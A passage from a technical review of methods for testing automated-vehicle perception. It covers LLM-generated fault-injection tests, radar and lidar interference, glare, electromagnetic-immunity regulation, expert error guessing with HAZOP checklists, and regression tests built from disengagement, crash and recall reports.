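Yuan and Kurdahi then trained the model on 600 corrected programs, after which it wrote each test in a single attempt. They evaluated it on 200 new combinations of scenario and fault. For the modular system, the share of programs that compiled and ran to the end rose from 55% to 89%. Similarity to the hand-built tests rose from 0.45 to 0.89. They measured this similarity with a video model that also helped select the training examples, so the comparison probably favours the trained version.

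The check in step 4 makes the tests less suitable for estimating risk. If a fault has no visible effect, the feedback may lead to different timing or a more severe fault, so the training examples underrepresent faults that the system masks. This could explain why the generated tests produced lower success rates than the bench in eleven of the table's twelve comparisons.

The exception is overtaking at 10% loss, with 62.33% for the generated tests and 54.58% for the bench. Failures were most common in this condition, and an engineer who relied on the generated tests would underestimate them by about a sixth. The gap may be due to chance, since two sets of 240 drives could easily differ by this much. Yuan and Kurdahi claim only that the generated tests preserve the main trends, and the table supports this for overtaking and for losses of 5% or more.

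They also estimate how much time the method saves. For R test runs and K types of fault, they calculate

hours by hand = 0.2R + 12K

hours with FaultGene = 0.2R + K/6

The formulas use assumed rather than measured preparation times of 12 hours per type of fault for an engineer and 10 minutes for FaultGene, a ratio of 72. Each run takes 12 minutes on the bench either way, so 1,000 runs with 20 types of fault take 440 hours with manual preparation and 203 with FaultGene, which is 2.16 times as fast. With 10,000 runs, FaultGene is only 1.12 times as fast. The estimate leaves out the work of building the reference tests for training.

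FaultGene generates tests without accounting for timing. Yuan and Kurdahi measure timing effects only afterwards, although real timing is one of the main reasons for using a bench.

### How one radar disturbs another

The ADDT bench feeds finished images to the computer, so it contains no camera, radar or sensor cable. Testing interference requires the real sensor.

Most car radars transmit chirps, short signals whose frequency rises steadily. The receiver mixes the echo with the signal the radar is currently sending, and the difference in frequency gives the distance. If the frequency rises by 26 MHz per microsecond, an echo from 60 metres away arrives after 0.4 microseconds and produces a difference of 10.4 MHz.

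A chirp from another car goes through the same mixing. Longman, Mardiks and colleagues (2026), in *Automotive Radar Performance in Environments with Multiple Interference Sources*, derive the result, from which the frequency at time t is

f(t) = (f_v − f_i + α_i τ) + (α_v − α_i) t

Here f_v and f_i are the starting frequencies of the disturbed and the interfering radar, α_v and α_i are the rates at which their frequencies rise, and τ is the arrival delay of the interfering radar's chirp.

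If both frequencies rise at the same rate, the second term is zero and the result is a steady tone, like that from an echo. If the tone falls within the radar's receiving band, the radar reports a false target. *Radar Communication for Combating Mutual Interference of FMCW Radars* (2018) gives an example of two identical radars facing each other, 70 metres apart. If both start their chirps at the same moment, a false target appears at 35 metres, because the other radar's signal travels the distance only once and the radar calculates distance for a round trip. Starting one chirp a microsecond later would move the false target 150 metres further away, so this kind of error requires the chirps to start at nearly the same time.

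If the two radars' frequencies rise at different rates, the interfering signal sweeps quickly through the receiving band. In an experiment in *Automotive Radar Interference Mitigation Using Adaptive Noise Canceller* (2019), one radar's frequency rose by 25.4 MHz per microsecond and the other's by 9.4. The difference changes by 16 MHz every microsecond, so the interfering signal crosses a 25 MHz band in about 1.6 microseconds. Such a short burst spreads its energy over all distances and raises the noise floor, the background level that an echo has to exceed. *Radar Interference Mitigation for Automated Driving* (Aydogdu, Keskin and colleagues, 2019) describes how a slight mismatch in rates instead produces a false target smeared over a range of distances and speeds.

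Interference is strong because it travels only one way. For two radars with the same power and antennas that point at each other,

interference / echo = 4π d⁴ / (σ r²)

where d is the distance to the target, r the distance to the other radar, and σ the target's radar cross section, a measure of how much it reflects. With both at 50 metres and σ = 10 m², roughly the value for a car, the interference arrives about 3,100 times as strong as the echo. Signal processing removes much of it because the burst is short and rarely matches the radar's own pattern.

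### Thirty radars against one

Longman and colleagues at General Motors measured how much interference remains. They exposed three radars (A, B and C) to as many as 30 others, both outdoors and in a chamber with absorbing walls. The targets were metal reflectors with a cross section of 10 m². An increase of 3 decibels (dB) doubles the noise power, and 10 dB multiplies it by ten.

| Radar | Interfering radars | Effect |
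|---|---|---|
| A, chamber | 5, 15 and 30, at 7 m | Noise floor up 2.5, 5 and 8 dB |
| B, chamber | 5, 15 and 30, at 7 m | Signal-to-noise ratio down about 1, 2.5 and 4 dB |
| A, outdoors | 15, at 5, 10 and 15 m | Noise floor up 6.5 dB, range down 31% |
| B, outdoors | Up to 30 | Range down from 200 to 80 m |

The outdoor distances were shorter than they would be on a road because the interfering radars were weak. Received interference falls with the square of the distance, so a radar with 1/121 of the power at 5 metres has the same effect as a full-strength one at 55 metres. The 15 radars around radar A represented long-range radars at 55, 110 and 165 metres.

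Because an echo weakens with the fourth power of the distance, a rise of N decibels in the noise floor multiplies a radar's range by 10^(−N/40). For 6.5 dB, this gives the 31% loss in the table. Radar B's drop from 200 to 80 metres corresponds to a rise of about 16 dB, although 30 interfering radars had raised its noise floor by only 4 dB in the chamber. Outdoors, ten of the 30 used chirps similar to Radar B's, and its signal-to-noise ratio fell sharply when these ten were switched on. A fault model for radar interference therefore has to specify the type of chirp as well as the number of radars.

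Radars lose weak or distant targets sooner as interference increases. Outdoors, radar B had trouble detecting a target at 180 metres with seven interfering radars and lost it with twelve. A pedestrian reflects much less than the metal targets, and a target with a tenth of their radar cross section would have a 44% shorter maximum detection range even without interference.

Whether interference makes a radar miss real objects or report false ones depends on how its detection threshold is set. Radar B's threshold rises with the noise, so it missed weak targets but reported no false ones. Radar C's threshold is fixed, and interference filled its output with false detections. The intersection simulations by Nascimento and colleagues do not show which design is safer, because they included no traffic behind the car.

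None of these experiments included a learned perception function. They show when the radar loses a reflector, but not whether the camera would have compensated for the loss or whether a fusion network would have accepted the false detections.

Longman and colleagues also simulated a motorway with increasing numbers of radar-equipped cars. Without countermeasures, the probability of detection stayed above 95% in light traffic but fell below 20% in the worst cases. Detection was worse in medium traffic than in dense traffic, because other vehicles block most of the interfering signals when traffic is dense. Of 143 vehicles in the medium scenario, 33 had a clear line of sight to the car, compared with 23 of 334 in the dense one. The most effective countermeasure gave each radar its own slots in time and frequency, which requires carmakers to coordinate.

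Roadside radars can also interfere with car radars. ECC's *Studies related to surveillance radar equipment* (2017), from the committee of European radio regulators, examined a rotating traffic radar mounted 4 metres above the ground. ECC found that this radar could raise the noise floor of a passing car's radar by about 10 dB, which shortens detection range by 45% in an affected measurement cycle. The traffic radar's beam is 1.8° wide and turns one to four times per second, so it points at any one car for at most 5 milliseconds per turn. Tracking software can probably bridge such brief gaps, but the study did not test this.

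### Lidars and stray light

A lidar measures how long its own laser pulse takes to return, and a pulse from another lidar can arrive during that wait, either directly or after scattering off a surface. Popko, Gaylord and Valenta (2020) measured both cases in *Interference measurements between single-beam, mechanical scanning, time-of-flight lidars*. Direct interference caused an average distance error of less than 1 metre. With scattered light, the error was two to four orders of magnitude larger and grew with the disturbed lidar's maximum range.

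These measurements give some reason to doubt that offline tests simulate crosstalk realistically. *Robo3D* imitates crosstalk by shifting a random share of the points by normally distributed distances, which places most false points near the real surface. Scattered interference can put them much further away. Engineers could test a particular lidar with the device that Grollius built for a dissertation on lidar interference. It sits in front of the lidar and produces an adjustable disturbance.

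*SSCATeR* (2025) reports an experiment with learned detectors, although they were detecting drones in the air, not road users. One network, PillarNet, produced 106 false detections, of which 20 contained or touched points from another lidar. The other, Aerial-PointPillars, produced 332, of which 33 did. Direct interference created many more false points than reflected interference but fewer of these false detections, probably because the direct points were much brighter than the drones in the training data, while the reflected points were about as bright as the drones. The number of false points is therefore a poor guide to how often a learned detector will produce false detections.

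A lidar can also interfere with itself. In compact models without moving parts, light from a very reflective surface can scatter inside the housing and reach pixels that should have stayed dark. In *Ghosts in the Point Clouds*, Gump, Henley and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this on real sensors and suppressed much of it in software. Road signs are designed to be highly reflective, so this interference is likely to be common on the road.

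The draft standard ISO 13228 will give lidar makers common test methods for resistance to interference and for false points. It covers only the sensor and excludes functional safety, so a lidar could do well in these tests even if the detector using its data handles the remaining errors poorly.

### Glare, flicker and flashing lights

Strong light entering a lens scatters between the glass surfaces and brightens parts of the image that should be dark. This lowers the contrast around a pedestrian, or completely hides a pedestrian who appears near the light source.

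Many LED lamps flicker, switching on and off too fast for people to see. If a brake light completes 100 cycles per second and is on for 2 milliseconds in each, a 1-millisecond exposure falls entirely while the light is off 70% of the time, and the camera records a braking car with its brake lights off. This happens mainly by day, because cameras use short exposures in bright light.

Emergency lights flash slowly enough to affect whole series of camera images. *PaniCar* (2025) reports tests of learned detectors on such images, including some from the front camera of a 2023 Tesla Model 3. In one pair of images, SSD, a widely used detector, detected a car with a confidence of 0.98 with the emergency lights off and 0.03 with them on. At a typical threshold of 0.5, the second result would leave the car off the object list. Confidence rose and fell with the flashing pattern, and the effect was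 strongest in the dark.

This experiment used a real camera and a learned detector, but it was open-loop and did not use Tesla's own software. Whether a vehicle would react too late depends on how long the detector loses the car and how long the tracker keeps the car in the object list without new detections. A tester could check this by replaying the video through the complete perception software and measuring the longest time the car is missing from the object list.

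### Radio signals in cables and chips

Radio transmitters, power lines and the car's own motors surround the sensors with electromagnetic fields. A cable picks these up like an antenna, most efficiently when it is about a quarter of a wavelength long, or an odd multiple of that. At 100 MHz, that quarter is 75 centimetres, a plausible length for a camera cable. Shielding keeps most of the energy out, but a worn connector can let it in.

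The effect of the disturbance depends on where it enters. On a digital link, it flips bits. If the receiver checks for errors, it discards the damaged image, and the driving software loses a frame, as in the ADDT tests. Inside an image sensor, each pixel starts as a small voltage. A disturbance added before the chip converts that voltage into a number becomes part of the picture, for example as stripes. No later check can detect this, because the chip transmits the altered values without error.

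Lidars have a similar weakness. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) showed in laboratory tests that a radio signal can enter the receiver circuit and change the measured distance. There appear to be few published measurements of how such disturbances affect a driving camera and its detector.

### What regulation tests

Carmakers have to show that their vehicles withstand electromagnetic fields before they can sell them in the many countries that apply UN Regulation No. 10. An older version, UNECE's *Regulation No 10 of the Economic Commission for Europe* (2012), requires the laboratory to expose the vehicle to a field of 30 volts per metre over most of the range from 20 MHz to 2 GHz while its wheels turn on rollers at about 50 km/h. The vehicle fails if, for example, its speed changes by more than 10%, the dipped headlights go out or the wipers stop.

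The current version, the 07 series, has applied since June 2025. According to the Council of the EU, it extends the immunity tests to 6 GHz. It also introduces automated driving systems. The test company Applus+ IDIADA, in *New Series 07 of Amendments to UN R10 Regulation on Electromagnetic Compatibility*, summarises the new requirement as keeping the vehicle in a safe mode during the test. GlobalAutoRegs (2025), a site that tracks vehicle rules, lists a supplement adopted in March 2026 that adds "missing failure criteria" for the braking test of automated vehicles, so the regulation had apparently described this test without defining a failure.

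Regulators are discussing whether the driving system must be active during the test. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a revised Supplement to the 07 series of amendments* (2026) would require it to be active and allow other methods if the system cannot work in the laboratory. A version from a week later, GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement to the 07 series of amendments* (2026), adds sensor performance to the functions the test protects. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2026) lists a supplement based on this work among the proposals for the UN forum's June 2026 session.

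The criteria in the 2012 text barely test perception. A car on rollers in an empty chamber has nothing to detect, so it can hold its speed while interference ruins its camera images. Running the driving system during the test helps only if the laboratory also gives it something to detect, such as a dummy or a radar target simulator, and records the object list with the field on and off. The extended frequency range also ends far below the 76 to 81 GHz that car radars use, so the test does not cover the mutual interference that Longman and colleagues measured.

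Criteria such as a stopped wiper also work only when a failure is obvious. If a field raises a detector's miss rate from 2 to 3 in 100, the laboratory needs nearly 4,000 independent images with the field and as many without it to have a good chance of detecting the change. At ten images per second, collecting 4,000 takes almost seven minutes for each frequency, and longer in practice, because successive images of the same dummy are far from independent.

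## Error guessing: tests chosen from experts' knowledge of likely failures

A test that needs thousands of images for each condition cannot cover every combination of fog, darkness and dirt. In error guessing, engineers use their knowledge of how earlier systems failed to choose which combinations to test. ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800 both list it as a way to derive test cases. However, an engineer may not write down a guess, and then nobody else can repeat or criticise it.

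### From a hunch to a test case

Suppose an engineer suspects that a new pedestrian detector will miss wheelchair users at dusk. Five steps turn this suspicion into a repeatable test:

1. The team lists the weaknesses it knows of from earlier projects, published studies and failure records.
2. It turns each weakness into a condition on the scene or the input, precise enough for a colleague to pick the same images. "Wheelchairs at dusk" becomes an occupied wheelchair, 20 to 40 metres away, after sunset and under street lights.
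3. It collects images that meet the condition, or alters existing ones if real ones are too rare.
4. It sets a pass criterion before running the detector, such as a detection in 95% of images.
5. It records why it chose the case, so that engineers can judge whether the reason still applies when they change the camera or the network.

A pass is weak evidence if the team collects too few images. With 20 independent images, a detector can miss one and still pass, so a detector that misses one wheelchair user in ten would pass about 39% of the time.

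Altered images bring another risk. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) warns that synthetic data can look realistic to people yet differ so much from real data that the results are meaningless. A small set of real dusk images is therefore a useful check on the altered ones, even if it is too small to serve as the test.

### A stop sign in fog

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, works through an example for BSI, the British standards body, in which a network has to find stop signs in camera images. The vehicle's safety analysis sets an acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles. Two of the resulting requirements are that the network finds a sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres and places it within 1.2 metres of its true position.

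Hawkins converts the requirements into a single criterion, a mean average precision (mAP) of at least 0.90, which must hold under these conditions:

| Condition | Levels |
|---|---|
| Rain | None, low, medium, high |
| Fog | None, low, medium, high |
| Glare angle | None, 0, 30, 60 |
| Ambient light | Normal, bright, dark |
| Obscuration | None, 10%, 50% |
| Damage | None, minor, severe |

mAP combines missed signs, false detections and badly placed boxes into a single score, so the developers still have to show that an mAP of 0.90 satisfies the original requirements.

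The levels form 1,728 combinations. The data set contains about 52,000 images of 43 kinds of sign, an average of about 1,200 per kind, so it probably has fewer images of stop signs than there are combinations. Hawkins asks for data on every viable combination. The developers fill gaps with synthetic images, using simple formulas for fog and generative AI for glare and rain. Someone still has to decide which combinations deserve the most attention.

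People who did not develop the network assemble the final test set, which includes extra images at the extremes of each range. After consulting domain experts, they also add combinations that are hard for human drivers or that caused problems for earlier automated systems, such as fog with an obscured sign in low light. They alter existing images when they cannot get real ones.

In the example, the testers then used error guessing to choose the condition for a stress test. Experts had identified fog as a particular problem for the vehicle's camera, so the testers increased the haze in the images until the network no longer met its requirement. The chosen network kept an mAP of 0.9 up to a haze level of 0.5.

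A haze level is hard to translate into an operational design domain because the same level can represent light fog in one image and dense fog in another, depending on the distance to the sign. If a level of 0.5 means that the colour of the fog replaces half of the light from the sign, then e^(−βd) = 0.5 in the fog formula used for Foggy Cityscapes. This corresponds to a visibility of about 350 metres for a sign 80 metres away and about 90 metres for a sign 20 metres away.

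Hawkins says the aim is to show that the network detects stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver. The criterion of 0.9 does not test this, because it comes from the vehicle's requirements rather than from measurements of drivers.

The haze result also does not settle the experts' original concern, because it covers haze alone and they were worried about haze, darkness and an obscured sign together. The network may fail at a much lower haze level when the sign is dark and half hidden. Hawkins gives no separate score for the combined images, and a pooled score could easily hide a failure. If a network finds 95% of the signs in 1,000 ordinary images but only 40% in 50 guessed ones, it still finds 92% overall. Testers should therefore report each guessed case separately.

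Hawkins mentions that the developers could respond to a failed case by renegotiating the requirements instead of retraining, for example by restricting the vehicle to a certain level of fog.

### Guide words for images

Experts who work without prompts tend to list the failures they remember best. Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), which chemical engineers developed in the 1970s, provides prompts. A team combines each parameter of a plant with guide words such as "no", "more" and "less", and asks what each combination would mean. For example, "more" applied to the flow through a valve means too much flow.

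*Identification of Potential Hazardous Events for an Unmanned Protective Vehicle* (2018) points out that the standard method has no guide words for the tasks of an automated vehicle. Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, in *CV-HAZOP*, adapted it to computer vision by following light from its source through the air, off objects, through the lens and sensor, and into the algorithm. They applied 17 guide words to 52 parameters along this path, which gave 884 combinations, and derived 947 entries from them. Some examples are:

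| Parameter | Guide word | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Intensity of a light source | More | Lit objects are overexposed |
| Texture of an object | No | The algorithm finds no reliable matches between two images |
| Positions of several objects | Spatial periodic | The algorithm confuses individual objects |
| Exposure of the sensor | Less | Details disappear in dark areas |

The third entry suggests a test with railings. A stereo camera estimates distance by matching points between images from two lenses. Suppose the lenses are 50 centimetres apart and the bars of a railing 20 metres away are 10 centimetres apart. If the algorithm matches a bar with its neighbour, it places the railing 16.7 or 25 metres away.

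Zendel and colleagues checked whether such hazards cause errors. Experts marked hazardous areas in three stereo data sets, including the KITTI street scenes, and the researchers ran six algorithms on the images. The error rate in the marked areas was 1.05 to 2.23 times that of the whole image. Boxes of the same size at random positions had about the same error rate as the whole image, so the experts picked out difficult areas better than chance.

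However, all six algorithms were conventional programs rather than learned networks. The KITTI results were also erratic, because correct distances were available for fewer than half of the pixels.

Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2017), in *Analyzing Computer Vision Data*, then reduced the list to 117 hazards for stereo vision and looked for them in existing data sets. They found usable examples of 48, but 50 did not appear in any of the data sets. One of the missing hazards was dried mud on the lens that blurs part of the image. A test that drew images only from these data sets would have missed it, however many images it used. These results are good evidence that a checklist can reveal gaps in test data, but they do not show how an algorithm would perform on the missing hazards.

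In the same study, Zendel and colleagues compared 13 hazard images from *Sintel*, an animated film, with 13 random ones. The two sets distinguished good algorithms from bad ones about equally well, but the researchers say the hazard images also help explain why a test failed.

*Hazard analysis of human-robot interactions with HAZOP-UML* (2016) notes that there is no systematic way to adapt the guide words to a new field, and that the method's success depends greatly on the analyst and the team. Engineers can apply guide words to more than images. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) applies them to a system's functions and the data that flow between them. Applying the guide word "late" to the object list that a planner receives gives the planner's latency test.

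### The checklist and learned networks

Zendel, Honauer and colleagues (2018) used the checklist to build WildDash, a data set for segmentation networks. They selected dashcam images from around the world and grouped the hazards into ten types, such as blur, particles in the air and windscreen effects. They rated each hazard in each image as absent, low or high.

The WildDash benchmark calculates the effect of a hazard from the scores in these three groups:

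impact = min(low, high) / max(none, low) − 1

For three networks, windscreen effects reduced the score by 33 to 39% and particles reduced it by 22 to 42%, while distortion reduced it by at most 6%. The experts had therefore identified conditions in which these networks do much worse.

The formula tends to exaggerate small effects because it compares the worse of two groups with the better of two. If the scores are 50 without a hazard, 52 with a low level and 51 with a high level, the formula gives a loss of 2%, even though both affected groups did better than the unaffected one. A loss of 39% is too large to explain this way. But the groups also contain different scenes, so some of the loss may come from darker or more crowded streets rather than the windscreen.

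WildDash also contains 15 negative test cases, in which the algorithm should recognise that it cannot give a reliable answer. An upside-down street scene, for example, is outside the task, but a network that still labels the road and cars correctly has not made a mistake. Zendel and colleagues accept either the correct label or an output marked as invalid.

### Corner cases by level

Taxonomies of corner cases, meaning rare and difficult situations, offer a different kind of prompt. *Corner Cases for Visual Perception in Automated Driving* (2021) sorts them into levels and links each level to methods for detecting such cases. *One Ontology to Rule Them All* (2022) reproduces a related scheme that also covers the sensors. Its camera examples include:

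| What is unusual | Example |
|---|---|
| The sensor itself | A dead pixel or broken lens |
| The light reaching the sensor | Dirt on the lens, overexposure |
| The region | European training data, American roads |
| A single object | An animal |
| The arrangement of a scene | People on a billboard |
| A sequence of images | A car accident |

The billboard leads to two tests. In the first, the car passes a life-size picture of a pedestrian on the billboard, and the object list must not include a person on the road. In the second, a real pedestrian stands in front of the billboard, and the detector must find her. The second test is necessary because developers could pass the first by making the detector ignore everything near billboards.

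A taxonomy helps a team notice that it has ten tests for dirty lenses and none for unusual scenes, but it does not show that a case is difficult. For example, a network trained on both European and American roads may have no trouble when the region changes from one to the other.

### Unsafe control actions

Guide words and corner cases mostly concern what the sensors receive. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the simulation studies used to time their faults, starts from the vehicle's actions instead. One test derived this way corrupts the radar data while the car is approaching the vehicle ahead.

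Evidence that such timing finds more failures is mixed. The OpenPilot experiments by Rubaiyat and colleagues could not separate the effect of timing from that of fault duration, and in STAFI timing mattered far less than the choice of bits.

### Selecting data by defect

Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, borrow from a branch of software testing in which testers design each test to expose a particular type of defect. In their procedure, testers choose a measure of data quality and the type of defect it addresses, add data until the measure reaches its target, and check whether the network's performance falls on the new data. They can then repeat this with another measure.

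Sahu and Carlan tested a network that missed 3.33% of stop signs in the original test images and 32.6% after they added synthetic snow. When they used a monitor to reject unfamiliar images, the miss rate among the remaining snowy images was 7.9%. A car would still need a safe response to the rejected images.

Sahu and Carlan's second example is a network that finds railway tracks. The test images covered 712 of the 714 possible pairs of labels (99.7%), but the weather labels included only sun, rain and cloud, so this figure did not account for fog. Knowing that trains also run in fog, Sahu and Carlan added it to all the images, and the mean overlap between predicted and correct areas fell from 57.68% to 43.87%.

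They did not compare their additions with randomly chosen data, and synthetic fog would reduce the score of almost any network. They also treated a fall in performance as a sign of good test data, but performance can fall because an image no longer shows a recognisable sign. The stop-sign network's miss rate was 98.33% on synthetic images designed to activate unusual patterns in it. A tester should check whether a person can still recognise the signs in those images before calling this a defect.

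### Test ideas from language models

Language models can also suggest test cases. *LLMs-Powered Real-Time Fault Injection*, for example, proposes using them to derive fault cases from written safety requirements. In *FaultGene*, an engineer specifies the fault and the model only writes the test program, so the engineer still does most of the guessing.

A useful evaluation would count how many proposals describe a possible situation with a checkable result, and how many of those are new. The second count matters because a model trained on published text may mostly repeat well-known weaknesses. Testers could check novelty against the CV-HAZOP list.

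### Failures that people do not imagine

People guess the failures they can picture, but networks often fail in other ways. In Ceccarelli and Secci's camera experiments, coloured fringes around objects harmed one detector far more than dirt on the lens did, though most engineers would probably have tested the dirt first.

*A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) argues that defining corner cases by traffic scenario suits learned perception poorly, and defines them relative to the training data instead. A child who runs out from behind a bus is difficult for the planner, but the detector may recognise her easily. A kangaroo is difficult for a detector trained in Germany but not for one trained in Australia.

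This is a strong objection to using only general checklists, but it applies less to experts who examine the training data. They can look for what is missing, as Zendel and colleagues did with the stereo test sets, and choose test cases that cover it. Automated tools can then help find the images. *Unifying Panoptic Segmentation for Autonomous Driving* (2022) presents experimental classifiers that pick frames with visual hazards out of a larger collection.

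Guessed test cases are also easy to explain, which helps engineers fix the failures they reveal. If a detector fails only on wheelchairs at dusk, the engineer knows which images to collect next. The work needed to produce the cases depends on whether a checklist already exists. Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that the CV-HAZOP checklist took nine experts a year to produce, but anyone can now use it.

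None of these studies compares what experts and an automated search find when each is given the same number of tests. A fair comparison would have to count distinct causes of failure. Otherwise, the 25 near-identical collisions that adaptive stress testing once returned would make the search look far more productive than an expert who correctly guessed one failure.

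## Field experience: tests built from disengagements, crashes and recalls

Field-derived tests start from failures that vehicles have already had, so engineers don't have to guess them. ISO 26262 lists these tests as evidence for safety mechanisms. Their value depends on which events are recorded and on whether a test built from one failure also catches related ones.

### From a recorded event to a regression test

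Suppose a safety driver takes over because the car starts to pull out in front of a cyclist. Engineers can turn this into a test in six steps:

1. They save the sensor data, object list, planned path and commands from the half minute before the takeover.
2. They reconstruct the scene by labelling the true positions and speeds of everyone involved.
3. They look for the cause. If the cyclist is missing from the object list, perception failed. If the software expected him to stop, prediction failed. If both were right and the car still pulled out, planning failed.
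4. They write a pass criterion, for example that the cyclist never has to brake harder than 2 m/s².
5. They vary the cyclist's speed, distance and clothing and the light, because developers could otherwise tune the software to one recorded cyclist. Adaptive stress testing can help choose the variations.
6. They run the test on every new software version, even after developers have fixed the fault. This makes it a regression test, which shows whether an old fault has returned.

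The third step requires the car's internal logs. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that a badly planned route can result from a fault in the planning software or from inaccurate sensor data. A short written description of the event rarely shows which of these was the cause.

A library of such tests grows quickly. Five speeds, five distances, three light levels and four kinds of clothing give 300 variations of one event. If the library has 1,000 events with 300 variations each, and each run lasts 30 seconds, testing one software version takes 2,500 hours of simulation, or about a day on 100 computers that run in real time.

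### Why replay fails when the car drives differently

Feeding recorded sensor data to a new software version is an open-loop test, so it works for a detector but not for a planner that drives differently from the old version.

For example, suppose the car in the recording drove on at 10 m/s, with another car 15 metres behind it at the same speed. The new software version brakes at 4 m/s². After two seconds it is 8 metres behind its recorded position, but the images still show the view from the recorded position. The car behind also keeps to its recorded path, because no car braked in front of it in the recording. The new version stops after 2.5 seconds, and the car behind hits it a quarter of a second later, in a collision that can't be used to judge the new software.

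Reactive simulation replaces the recorded car with a model that responds to what happens in front of it. If the model also brakes at 4 m/s² after a reaction time of 1 second, it stops 5 metres behind the car ahead. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the two just touch. The result depends on the assumed reaction time, so testers should run the case with a realistic range of values.

The simulation also needs new sensor data once the car leaves its recorded path. Testers can generate new images or give the planner an object list directly, but both may remove the original fault. If the detector missed the cyclist because of a reflection on a wet road, the test will pass if the generated image lacks that reflection. For a perception failure, it is safer to also run the original images through the new detector. Testers can also replay the recording unchanged until the new version's path differs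 from the recorded one by, say, half a metre, and let the other road users react only from then on.

### What would have happened without the takeover

When a safety driver takes over, engineers can't see what the car would have done next, so they simulate it. According to DV Hardware, a technology news site, Google simulated 69 takeovers in which its drivers had not trusted the car to do the right thing. The car crashed in 13 of the simulations. The other 56 may include near misses worth turning into tests, but a count of takeovers overstates the number of crashes that drivers prevented.

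Waymo, the robotaxi company that grew out of Google's project, applied the same method to a larger data set. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles of driving. It lists every actual contact with another road user or object, along with events in which the operator took over and a simulation of the drive without the takeover ended in contact. The simulated contacts depend on how Waymo models other people's behaviour. If the simulated drivers brake too readily, the simulations will produce too few contacts.

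Developers can also reconstruct crashes between human drivers and replace one driver with their own system. Police reports, unlike sensor logs, often give only estimated speeds, and small errors in speed can change the outcome. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 25 metres ahead, and the simulated car reacts after half a second and brakes at 7 m/s². At 50 km/h it stops after about 21 metres. At 60 km/h it needs 28 metres and hits the pedestrian at about 24 km/h. Results also depend on which driver the system replaces. If it replaces a driver who was speeding, it may avoid the crash just by obeying the limit, which does not test how well it responds to someone else's mistake.

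### What disengagement reports count

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) requires companies that test automated cars to report disengagements, in which the automated mode ends because the technology failed or the driver had to take control for safety. According to *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (2021), the annual reports give the date, place and cause of each event and the monthly mileage of each vehicle. They are one of the few public sources that cover several developers.

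*Safety Challenges and Analysis of Autonomous Electric Vehicle Development* (2023) reports 159,870 disengagements between September 2014 and November 2018, 48% from Apple and 44% from Uber. So any percentage calculated from the pooled data mostly reflects these two companies' cars.

The rates also vary too much to measure safety. The pooled data average one disengagement every 23 miles over 3.7 million miles. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* gives the lowest rate of any manufacturer in 2019 as 76 per million miles, or one every 13,000 miles. Some of this difference reflects better software, but companies also report differently and drive on different roads. The rate can also fall without any change to the software, because drivers intervene less as they come to trust the car.

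Ward (2024), in *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles*, used language processing to group the 2023 reports by their descriptions and assigned causes to the groups by hand. This method quickly finds common complaints that deserve a test. But it cannot recover a cause that a company left out of its description, and two companies may describe the same failure in different words.

### The 44% figure

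Rubaiyat and colleagues justify their focus on sensor faults with the finding that perception caused 44% of reported disengagements. They call this a majority, although it is less than half. The figure comes from *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2018), which covers California reports on 144 vehicles that drove 1,116,605 miles, with 5,328 disengagements and 42 accidents.

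The data cover 2014 to 2017 according to the abstract, but 2014 to 2016 according to the slides by Banerjee and colleagues. Even the newest records are about nine years old, and they describe test cars with perception software that developers have since replaced. The reports from that period are also less detailed. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) notes that before 2018 some companies did not make clear whether a disengagement was initiated by the car, initiated by the driver or planned. A planned disengagement need not involve any failure.

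The same paper cites a later analysis by Boggs and colleagues, with quite different shares:

| Reported cause | Share of disengagements |
|---|---|
| Planning | 35% |
| Hardware and software | 26% |
| Perception | 21% |
| Control | 7% |

This does not show that perception improved, because the two analyses cover different reports and may sort causes differently. If a car fails to detect a cyclist and plans a path through him, one company may report a perception problem and another a planning problem. The shares also give every disengagement equal weight, although Banerjee and colleagues' data contain 127 disengagements for every accident. Neither analysis is a good basis for deciding how much testing perception needs today.

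### Crash reports, investigations and recalls

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles under its Standing General Order. These reports can quickly lead to investigations. After a Waymo car struck a child near a school in January 2026, NHTSA opened an investigation within the month, and its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) identifies a crash report as the trigger.

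Crash reports miss dangerous behaviour that does not cause a crash. In October 2025 NHTSA began investigating Waymo cars that drove past stopped school buses, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) gives media reports as the trigger. Tests built only from crash reports would not have included this scenario.

Recall reports often give a cause and a remedy, which helps in designing tests, but they can appear late. US law requires a manufacturer to report a safety defect even if it has already fixed the vehicles. NBC Washington's *Waymo issues recall for 1,200 driverless vehicles over minor crashes* (2025) describes a defect in Waymo's software, which sometimes failed to detect chains, gates and similar barriers. At least seven low-speed crashes followed between 2022 and 2024. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the recall covered 1,212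 vehicles with software older than the release of 7 November 2024. Waymo had updated them all by late December 2024 but filed the recall only in May 2025. A competitor that relied on recalls for test ideas would have learned of the problem more than two years after the first crash.

The chains make a good test case for any developer. At 20 metres, a chain 1 centimetre thick is less than one pixel thick in the image from a camera with 30 pixels per degree. Lidar beams 0.2° apart are 7 centimetres apart at that distance, so a chain hanging across a driveway can fall between two of them. A test should vary the chain's height and thickness and the distance at which the car first has a clear view of it.

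A company's own fleet logs are the richest source, because they also include events with no crash, complaint or takeover. Outsiders rarely see these logs and learn only what the company publishes or a regulator demands.

### A school bus and a change in prediction

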